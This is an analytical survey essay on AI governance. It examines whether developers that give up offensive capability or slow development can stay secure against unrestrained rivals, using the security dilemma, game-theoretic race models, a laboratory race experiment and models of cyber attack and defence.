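# The security of restrained AI developers against less restrained rivals

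## What it means to give up offensive capability

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence sometimes choose to hold back by not building a dangerous system, turning away a customer, or waiting. Researchers in AI governance have not settled whether a developer that holds back can stay secure against a competitor that does not. Most of the relevant theory comes from the study of arms races between states.

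The simplest case involves two developers of about equal strength, both with the staff, money and chips to train the most capable systems. One, the restrained developer, will not build or use AI for attack. The other, the unrestrained rival, accepts no such limit, or accepts one in public and ignores it in secret. Offensive capability here means the ability to harm, disable or coerce another actor, by cyberattack, weapons or other means. Neither side can overpower the other at first, but the worry is that this may not last after a few years of unequal effort. The classic answer is a central authority able to stop anyone from building or using dangerous AI (the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "singleton"). No such authority exists, so the restrained developer has to protect itself.

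### Three kinds of restraint

Writers on the subject use "restraint" for policies that have little in common. The simplest is not to build a dangerous capability. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave an example from nuclear strategy in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Missile submarines assured each superpower that it could strike back after an attack, and the way to undermine that assurance was to hunt the submarines. A state that wanted to give up offensive capability could therefore choose not to research or buy anti-submarine weapons.

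A developer can also build the capability and promise not to use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses such a policy for the United States, which would keep developing powerful AI while demonstrating that it would not use that AI to threaten the survival of other nations.

A developer can instead slow all of its AI work, including the harmless parts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours the furthest-reaching version, a "Halt", which is a global moratorium on the most advanced systems until researchers have good reason to think that work can resume without catastrophe. Barnett and Scher want states to do this together, which is very different from one developer stopping alone. A milder version is to stop racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts an actor as racing only if its main aim is to reach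 artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of cognitive work) before anyone else, so by that definition a developer can stop racing and still make steady progress.

Arguments about one of these policies often do not hold for the others. Even if a long pause would give a rival the lead, a developer that keeps pace in research and refuses only to build attack tools would not necessarily fall behind.

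### Three dangers

The danger people usually have in mind is being overtaken and then coerced: the rival pulls ahead and dictates terms.

Another danger is preventive attack, meaning an attack made now because the attacker expects the other side to be stronger later. A restrained party faces this danger when it looks strong and its rival does not believe its promise never to use its systems to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot or will not make a credible commitment not to dominate others. Patell and Guest add that even if AI may never be able to shift the balance of power dramatically, the risk of extreme action against the United States could still rise if its adversaries thought that it might.

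The third danger is commercial. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list what a company can lose by being cautious. It spends money and time on testing, forgoes revenue from products it declines to build, and perhaps loses the advantage of being first, though they note that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneer. A developer can also lose state contracts without any action by a foreign rival. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic refused contract language that the Pentagon wanted, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Until then, the Pentagon had deployed Anthropic's systems more widely than those of any other AI provider.

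The problem is hard because a policy that reduces one danger tends to increase another. If a developer chooses not to build a weapon, its rival has less reason to strike early, but the developer is also less able to respond to coercion. Building the weapon and promising not to use it lets the developer keep pace, but the rival can see the weapon and has no way to verify the promise. Slowing all development may calm a nervous rival, but it reduces the developer's sales and weakens its own defences.

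### The security dilemma

Jervis calls the underlying trap the security dilemma, in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make other states less safe. The problem is common between states but rare inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, whatever the British intended. When other states arm in response to such a threat, all of them end up spending more on arms and are more afraid of each other.

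The severity of the security dilemma depends first on how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other does not. Jervis thought fear of this outcome was the strongest driver of the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs. Americans disagreed about the same risk when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Askell and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies, which they argue are more willing to cooperate on safety when they have "low exposure", meaning that they lose little if the others fail to reciprocate.

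Two further variables decide how far states can escape the security dilemma. One is the offence-defence balance, which Jervis splits into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. Arms races result when defence costs more than the attacking force it offsets, and crises turn into wars when striking first is better. The other variable is whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. If they can, peaceful states recognise each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it starts to acquire offensive weapons. The two variables combine into four situations.

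| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States can find security only by menacing others, and striking first pays. | The dilemma persists in a milder form. States of similar size can be secure with similar forces. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and will get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive forces. |

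Jervis thought Europe before 1914 closely resembled a world in which attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike, largely because statesmen believed that attacking was easier than defending. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can therefore do as much damage as the balance itself. This matters for AI because nobody has yet seen its full military effects.

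No defence against nuclear weapons works, yet Jervis treats them as defensive in effect, because whoever attacks will be destroyed in turn. A developer that gives up every means of harming others also gives up the ability to deter attacks by threatening retaliation.

Not everyone accepts that the variables matter much. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) defends a structural realist theory, which explains what states do mainly by the absence of any power above them. He concludes that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete. If he is right, a state that restrains itself should expect little in return, even when defence is strong. Jervis sees more room for restraint to work, and most proposals for safe restraint depend on his being right.

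### Decisive strategic advantage

For AI, the dispute over how much harm a developer would suffer from being exploited is mostly about how much power a lead can give. The most extreme possibility is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Bostrom, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, defines this as having technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

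Some argue that AI could confer a decisive military advantage. On this view, sufficiently capable systems would automate most labour, including scientific research and the development of better AI. Each advance would then speed up the next, and the leader's economic and technical superiority would become military superiority, with weapons that nobody else could match. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes in this scenario cyberattacks that might completely disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of an American race, who finds it plausible that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid enough take-off.

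A lead in AI might not give a state a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a country that can still answer an attack with a nuclear strike has a deterrent, which AI would have to undermine. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the lead may need to be very long, because an AI at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 even if one at level 16 could not. Such a lead is hard to get. Returns to extra computing power may diminish, and competitors can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's or steal the leader's model outright. On a five-step scale of security, the big AI companies stood at about two or three in 2025. A competitor that saw defeat coming could also turn to sabotage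 or missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard any of this as conclusive, since AI might also improve security or find more efficient training methods that keep the leader in front.

A restrained developer can take less comfort from these doubts than it might seem. An unrestrained laggard can use theft, sabotage and missile strikes to help it catch up with a leader, but a restrained laggard has given up such offensive acts. The point about levels helps only a developer that stays close to its rivals. One that declines to build attack tools but otherwise keeps pace is a level or two behind in one field, whereas one that stops development for years may fall fifteen levels behind.

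A developer can also do great harm with a lead that isn't decisive. Askell and colleagues imagine a company whose tools for cyber offence and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. Its competitors would have good reason to worry even if that lead fell well short of letting it dominate the world.

### Dual use

A developer of general-purpose AI can rarely give up offensive capability and keep the rest, because so much of the technology is dual use, meaning that it serves both protective and harmful ends. For example, when an AI system finds a flaw in a program's code, the program's owner can use the flaw to write a repair, and an intruder can use it to get in. The work of finding the flaw is the same in both cases. Researchers can measure how well AI systems find flaws, but they can't tell from that measurement which side gains. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense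 Balance* (2025) stresses that it matters who has access to an advance, how much it costs to run, how fast it works, and how far the best system is ahead of the cheapest. A flaw-finder is a defensive tool in practice if software makers have it to themselves for six months, but it may not be if everyone gets it on the same day.

Diplomats in the 1930s also struggled to classify tanks and aircraft as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks, held that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is facing. The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even if no fine line divided them. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon. Fixed fortifications cannot invade anyone, and weapons that rely on surprise are of little use except for attack. Some AI systems are also clear cases, such as a program that only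 installs software repairs, which is hard to turn into a weapon. But developers compete over general-purpose systems, which fall between the clear cases. Woodrow Wilson once wanted to arm merchant ships with guns only at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. It is hard to think of an equivalent restriction for a system that can do such a wide range of tasks.

Jervis's submarine example also runs into trouble here, as he acknowledged. A state that does no anti-submarine research cannot know what the other side's research might achieve, so it cannot be sure its own submarines are safe. Anti-submarine forces also have an innocent use, protecting shipping. Both difficulties apply to AI developers. A developer that never studies how AI breaks into networks will be poor at keeping AI out of its own, and the skill of breaking in is close to the coding skill its customers pay for.

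Restraint in general-purpose AI usually slides from the first policy towards the second, from leaving the capability unbuilt to having it and promising not to misuse it, which is the version outsiders find hardest to check. *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a short online post, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion by treating AI capabilities as offence and AI safety as defence. It places AI in the worst of Jervis's four cases because outsiders cannot credibly tell which of the two an organisation is investing in, though it concedes that the analogy feels weak. One weakness is that keeping one's own system under control does nothing to stop a rival's attack.

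### Companies and states

All of this theory was developed for states, and companies operate under different rules. Two rival companies in one country share courts, regulators and customers. Askell and colleagues describe how market pressure, liability and regulation make carelessness expensive, and they suggest this is why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not compete by cutting back on safety. The same forces protect a restrained company, which can call the police and sue if a competitor breaks into its network.

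For AI these protections are weaker than in older industries. Buyers and most regulators cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a catastrophe. A company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another. Industries sometimes police themselves. The American nuclear operators' institute, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's scheme, and Askell and colleagues suspect this is because a government regulator backs it with real sanctions.

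Agreements between states have no comparable enforcement. Jervis points out that no institution can make and enforce international law, and that even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. A state that gives up a weapon is therefore relying on the good faith of other states' future leaders.

The two kinds of rivalry also overlap when the competing companies are in different countries. Neither country's law binds both companies, and each government may regard the foreign company's progress as a military matter. A company in that position can give up its own attack tools and still depend on protection from a state that has kept such tools.

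## Models of the race and the price of caution

A developer that takes more care than its rivals usually moves more slowly, and game theorists have modeled how much care it can take before it loses. In the models below, developers race to build a powerful AI system, and cutting corners makes them faster but raises the risk of a disaster. "Restraint" here means slowing down for safety. None of the models includes theft, sabotage or attacks between rivals, so they cover the danger that a rival pulls ahead but leave out most of the dangers of giving up weapons.

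### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

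A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader chooses safety s. The team behind can win only if it sets its own safety below s minus the leader's lead. If it undercuts by the smallest possible margin, its AI works with a probability of about s − lead, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to undercut when

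s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader can raise its safety to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, before the team behind has a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. If two teams are evenly matched, the lead is zero, so each keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

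In this calculation the trailing team fears a disaster and holds back when the risk is not worth taking, but an unrestrained rival might not. If the rival always chooses zero safety, its score equals its capability, and the leader wins only if its own safety stays below its lead. The leader therefore cuts its safety from 0.6 to just under 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to just over 70%. This case does not appear in the paper but follows from the model's rules by arithmetic. With the paper's payoffs, no rational team would always choose zero safety, because winning without precautions guarantees a disaster, so the case represents a rival that does not believe in the danger.

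The same rules show what happens when one side binds itself to complete safety. All the rows below assume a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, and those after the first are again calculated from the rules.

| What the teams do | Who wins, and at what safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each responds to the other | Leader, 0.6 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
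| Laggard takes no precautions | Leader, just under 0.3 | just over 70% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Laggard binds itself to complete safety | Leader, 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Leader binds itself to complete safety, laggard responds | Laggard, just under 0.7 | just over 30% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Leader binds itself to complete safety, laggard takes no precautions | Laggard, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Restraint raises a laggard's payoff here from 0.30 to 0.50 if the leader believes the laggard will keep to it. But the leader has little reason to believe this, because once the leader has settled on complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety level of just under 0.7 and get a payoff of 0.70.

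If only the leader restrains itself, it loses the race and its payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.35. The chance of disaster also falls, from 40% to about 30%, because the laggard no longer has to skimp on safety as much to win. The leader's caution therefore makes everyone safer but lowers its own payoff, provided the rival also fears disaster. If the rival does not, the leader's caution lets a team that is certain to cause a disaster win.

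Better relations allow the leader more safety only if its rival weighs the risks. Against such a rival, the formula lead/e gives the leader's level of safety, which rises as enmity (e) falls. At the maximum enmity of 1, safety equals the lead. A reckless rival imposes that same level whatever the enmity.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random from a range, and a wider range makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows every team's capability. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%.

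Teams that know less about their own and their rivals' capabilities take fewer risks because they cannot tell when cutting corners would be worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

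Full information can, however, be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. The paper still generally favours fewer teams and recommends merging them, building trust between them or giving them common aims. It also suggests that hostile teams might keep their progress secret, but acknowledges that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

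That advice would be awkward for anyone who hopes to check on a rival. It depends on the model's assumption that each team chooses only once and the race then ends, so no team can use what it learns to reward a careful rival or punish a careless one.

### A laggard that cuts corners

In a race that lasts for years, developers can also wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states with that choice. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level as time passes. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy without risk and win. The payoff is −1 for both states if there is a disaster, −e for a state that loses the race (e is again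 its enmity, here always below 1), and 0 for the winner.

The danger comes from a laggard that deploys as soon as it has learned to build something useful. In one of the paper's examples, a state that deploys at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. If it waited until it had caught up by one level, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance of disaster.

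Whether the lagging state waits depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that deploying a crude version of the technology settles the race. If that product is very low, both states can wait until the technology is safe. If it is moderate, the laggard stays out while it is behind, but both states deploy early once it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. If it is high, the laggard risks deploying early while it is behind and becomes more careful after catching up, so a closer race is safer. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and two who are level have little reason to risk disqualification. The runner most tempted to cheat is slightly behind and can't win otherwise.

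The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the motive for preventive attack.

Evenly matched rivals can be the safest pair in this model, although they were certain to cause a disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because evenly matched rivals here have a reason to wait when waiting makes the technology safer and either side may still win later. Keeping a lead in order to have time for safety can therefore backfire if it leaves a hostile rival behind but still capable. A lead so large that the rival gives up would avoid this.

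Safety research can also increase the overall risk of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, there are stable outcomes in which neither state deploys at its limit, as long as doing so carries a risk above about 20% per attempt. Below about 17%, both states always deploy at their limit. An improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using versions they had previously held back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing modest safety advances until the advances are large enough to outweigh this effect. But when enmity is high, a rival may already be deploying its most powerful version, in which case any improvement helps.

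These results describe the best case, because the paper reports the lowest-risk outcome wherever the model allows several stable ones. Real states could easily end up in a worse outcome. The other findings are conditional, but in this model more enmity never lowers the risk.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

Two rivals could also agree to stop racing, provided that each prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary paper, looks for such an agreement. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

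In the model, two states, a leader and a laggard, decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, which is profitable, or an accident, which harms both states. Any discovery might also lead to "transformative AI", which gives its owner a lasting benefit and the other state a lasting loss. Without an agreement, both states race until one develops transformative AI or the laggard falls too far behind and drops out.

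Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a steady supply of technology without paying for the research, and both states have fewer accidents because only one is testing new designs. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both go back to racing permanently.

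The pact enforces itself because the laggard never loses the ability to race. If the leader instead makes regular cash payments to keep the laggard out, the leader moves further ahead every year, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and eventually the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will not accept the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Cash works in some versions of the model, including some where sharing technology does not, but it fails where ordinary discoveries come quickly and transformative AI is far away.

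A laggard state that is very close to the leader would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead sees no need to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In one of the paper's examples, the pact works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three, the leader stops sharing.

The effect does not appear in every case. If ordinary discoveries bring little profit, a distant laggard gives up even without an agreement. If they are too profitable, no distance produces the effect. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share with a laggard however far behind it is, to stop it from experimenting. The effect also needs high stakes. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm to the loser in their example from 4 to 1 per period, the leader was no longer worried enough about losing to share anything.

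The pact can survive poor monitoring because secret cheating is often unprofitable. One extension of the model lets the laggard do research in secret. It has to fund that research, it cannot openly use what it finds, and any accident exposes the cheating. If transformative AI is probably many years off, or accidents are common or very damaging, the laggard does better by honouring the deal. Another extension hides the leader's discoveries from the laggard. The leader then hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. This pact can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing new may run out of things to share and appear to be cheating. Each extension hides only one side's activity, so the paper does not show that a pact would work if both sides' activities were hidden.

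Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as their historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted a simple ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had judged able to build them within a decade. The final text of 1968 promised these states access to civilian nuclear technology. Roughly 40 countries could now build a nuclear weapon, but only nine have done so.

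The case supports the theory only in part. One historian, whom Stafford and Trager cite but disagree with, denies that the US government intended the treaty as a trade. Some studies find that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The treaty also came with inspectors, so it can't show whether a pact would work without them.

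For a laggard worried about its security, a more basic weakness of the pact is that it does not limit what the leader may do after getting transformative AI. The laggard agrees that the leader will get transformative AI first, and the model ends at that moment.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma. Each side wants to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race. People who think a race is unavoidable often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

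The tables below give the row player's payoff first. The trust dilemma uses the numbers in *The Manhattan Trap* but reverses the order of the two unequal pairs. The paper's order, read the usual way, would make holding back the best choice in every case. The prisoner's dilemma changes only the payoff from racing alone, from 2 to 12.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
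| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Race** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Trust dilemma**

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The disagreement is therefore about how much a state would benefit from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of racing's advocates, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that they put survival first. On those assumptions, a rival that sees the project coming has good reason to attack it. A system able to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the sudden progress needed to build it would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. A state might therefore win the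 race and still be worse off than under mutual restraint.

The game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma if a state believes it can hide or defend the project, keep the system under control and keep its own institutions intact. An advocate of racing who is confident on all three points can accept the framework and still want to race.

The amount of trust a state needs in a trust dilemma also depends on the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than about an 11% chance of doing the same. *The Manhattan Trap* uses this reasoning to argue that checks on a rival can be far from perfect. But a state that puts survival first would surely count falling under a rival's power as much worse than 0. If that payoff is −50, the required chance rises to 86%. If racing together is also nearly as disastrous, at −40, the required chance falls to 56%.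 These figures are illustrative, but they show that the case for trusting a rival on weak evidence depends on mutual racing being almost as bad as defeat.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state races despite the danger. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it races. It would hold back only if its estimate for China fell below 10%.

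### A race in the laboratory

Very little of this theory has been tested against data. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers play a race online for money. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Each player ran an imaginary company and in every round chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

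Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. A setback was more likely the more often the player had chosen Unsafe. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These groups were playing different games, as the last section defines them. According to the paper's calculations, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. In the 10% group, two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61, so both did better by racing. In the 60% group that figure fell to 27, and a player who raced alone against a safe opponent could expect 49. Both are less than 59, so the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe is a trust dilemma, as it is in the 90% group.

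The players still raced, choosing Unsafe from the second round on about 64% of the time in the 10% group and about 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups, but they found none. They also measured each player's general taste for risk with a separate gamble, and it did not predict how that player raced.

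They added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. The drop from 64% to 56% is statistically significant but modest, and other differences between the groups may explain part of it. The groups played on different dates, and South Africans made up about two thirds of the 10% group but less than a quarter of the 60% group. (A caption in the paper describes the effect the wrong way round, as more Unsafe play at higher risk.)

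The opponent's previous choice mattered more. If the opponent chose Unsafe in one round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next roughly doubled. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

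To explain the results they built an evolutionary model, in which players in a population copy whichever strategies earn more. Han and other colleagues had studied AI races with such models since 2020. The new one has four strategies:

- Always Safe chooses Safe in every round.
- Always Unsafe chooses Unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move.
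- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

If players closely copy successful strategies, Always Unsafe dominates when the maximum risk is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe, which ignores the rival's behaviour, never does well, because an opponent that plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on stays half a step ahead and takes the prize at almost no risk.

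The success of Conditionally Safe at 90% depends on the model's rule that only winners suffer setbacks. Against an unsafe opponent, it finishes half a step behind and so escapes the risk. The loser of a real AI race would not be protected from a disaster caused by the winner's system. The model also matches the data best when players copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random, so the match is poor evidence of which strategies people used. Stafford and Trager object more broadly that the evolutionary approach of Han and colleagues lets a process like natural selection weed out unsafe developers, whereas real developers plan ahead and one failure can harm everyone.

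The experiment shows that people with a little money at stake will match a rival's risky behaviour even when mutual caution would pay them more. It cannot show how much of their risk-taking came from competition, because nobody played alone for comparison. Extending the result to states and firms is even harder. The players were individuals who made each decision within two minutes, could not talk to their opponents and would never meet them again. A government or a large company has advisers, regulators and a reputation to protect, and it can negotiate with its rival before either acts.

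## Whether defence can hold without offensive tools

The race models cover rivals that try to outpace each other but never attack. A restrained developer also has to survive a rival that does attack. Because it has given up the means to strike back, its defences have to be ready before the attack.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reduce the contest between attack and defence to three lengths of time. Attack time is how long an attacker needs to plan and carry out an attack. Defence time is how long a defender needs to put a defence in place, and lag is how far the defender trails the attacker. The paper is about autonomous AI systems that try to disable one another, but the same comparison also applies to the companies and states that build them.

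The clock starts when the leader reaches the level of AI it needs for an attack. The defender gets there later and only then starts on its defences, so it holds out if

attack time > lag + defence time.

Suppose the attack takes six months, the defence takes four, and the lag is three. The defences are then ready after seven months, one month after the attack, so the defender loses even though defending is quicker than attacking. The table shows how different policies and events would change this result. The figures are illustrations calculated from the condition above, not estimates.

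| Change | Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 3 | Exposed for 1 month |
| Defenders get the newest AI two months sooner | 6 | 4 | 1 | Safe by 1 month |
| Faster repairs halve the defence time | 6 | 2 | 3 | Safe by 1 month |
| Export controls slow only the attacker by half | 9 | 4 | 3 | Safe by 2 months |
| A chip shortage slows both sides by half | 9 | 6 | 3 | Attack and defence finish together |
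| Better AI halves both times | 3 | 2 | 3 | Exposed for 2 months |
| The defender pauses for three months | 6 | 4 | 6 | Exposed for 4 months |

In this example, the chip shortage helps the defender only because attacking takes longer than defending. If defending took longer, slowing both sides would hurt the defender. Better AI shortens the attack by three months and the defence by two, but it doesn't reduce the lag. If both attack and defence became almost instant, the defender would be exposed for as long as it lagged.

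Refusing to build attack tools changes any of the three times only if defenders need attack skills to prepare a defence, or if the refusal slows the developer's other work.

Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as ranges. If each figure in the example has a standard deviation of one month and the errors are independent, the attacker has about a 72% chance of getting through. Cutting the lag from three months to one lowers that to about 28%.

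Whether a rival would attack at those odds depends on how bad failure would be for it. Suppose, again for illustration, that it values victory at 10 and leaving the defender alone at 4. If a failed attack brings retaliation and is worth −10, the rival should attack only when its chance of success is above 70%. If failure just wastes some effort and is worth 3, the threshold drops to about 14%. At odds of 28%, the rival would therefore attack if it expected no retaliation, but hold back if it did. A developer that gives up retaliation needs better defences than one that keeps it, unless other penalties take its place. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention refusing to trade with the attacker, a penalty that a restrained developer could still use.

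They also find that attacks become less attractive when there are many rivals, or when nobody is sure who is ahead. An attacker then has more opponents to defeat, and one of them may strike first. A developer that cannot attack does not add to the fear of a first strike, though it benefits if its rivals fear each other.

The paper is pessimistic overall. It argues provisionally that attack time will be shorter than defence time and shorter than the lag, and either condition would be enough for the attacker to win. The argument about defence time draws on research into cyberattacks, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little.

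### How the balance shifts with investment

That research includes a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* It concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that the developers and users of the software do not know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each finds one flaw per unit of effort. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If A and D are the two sides' efforts, and neither is above N, the attacker can expect to have

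A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides rarely find the same ones. Later the defender has found so many flaws that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare it to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as one along half of it, since an attacker can go through any gap.

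This is good news for a restrained developer, because in the model a defender can become safe by searching hard enough for flaws, without threatening the attacker. But reaching the turning point may take much more searching. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible under current methods of development. In the model, if a system has 1,000 flaws, doubling both sides' effort from 10 to 20 raises the number of flaws the attacker can use from 9.9 to 19.6.

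The formula also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. Suppose each side finds eight of ten flaws, but the defender has repaired only one. The attacker can then expect 7.2 usable flaws instead of the 1.6 the formula gives.

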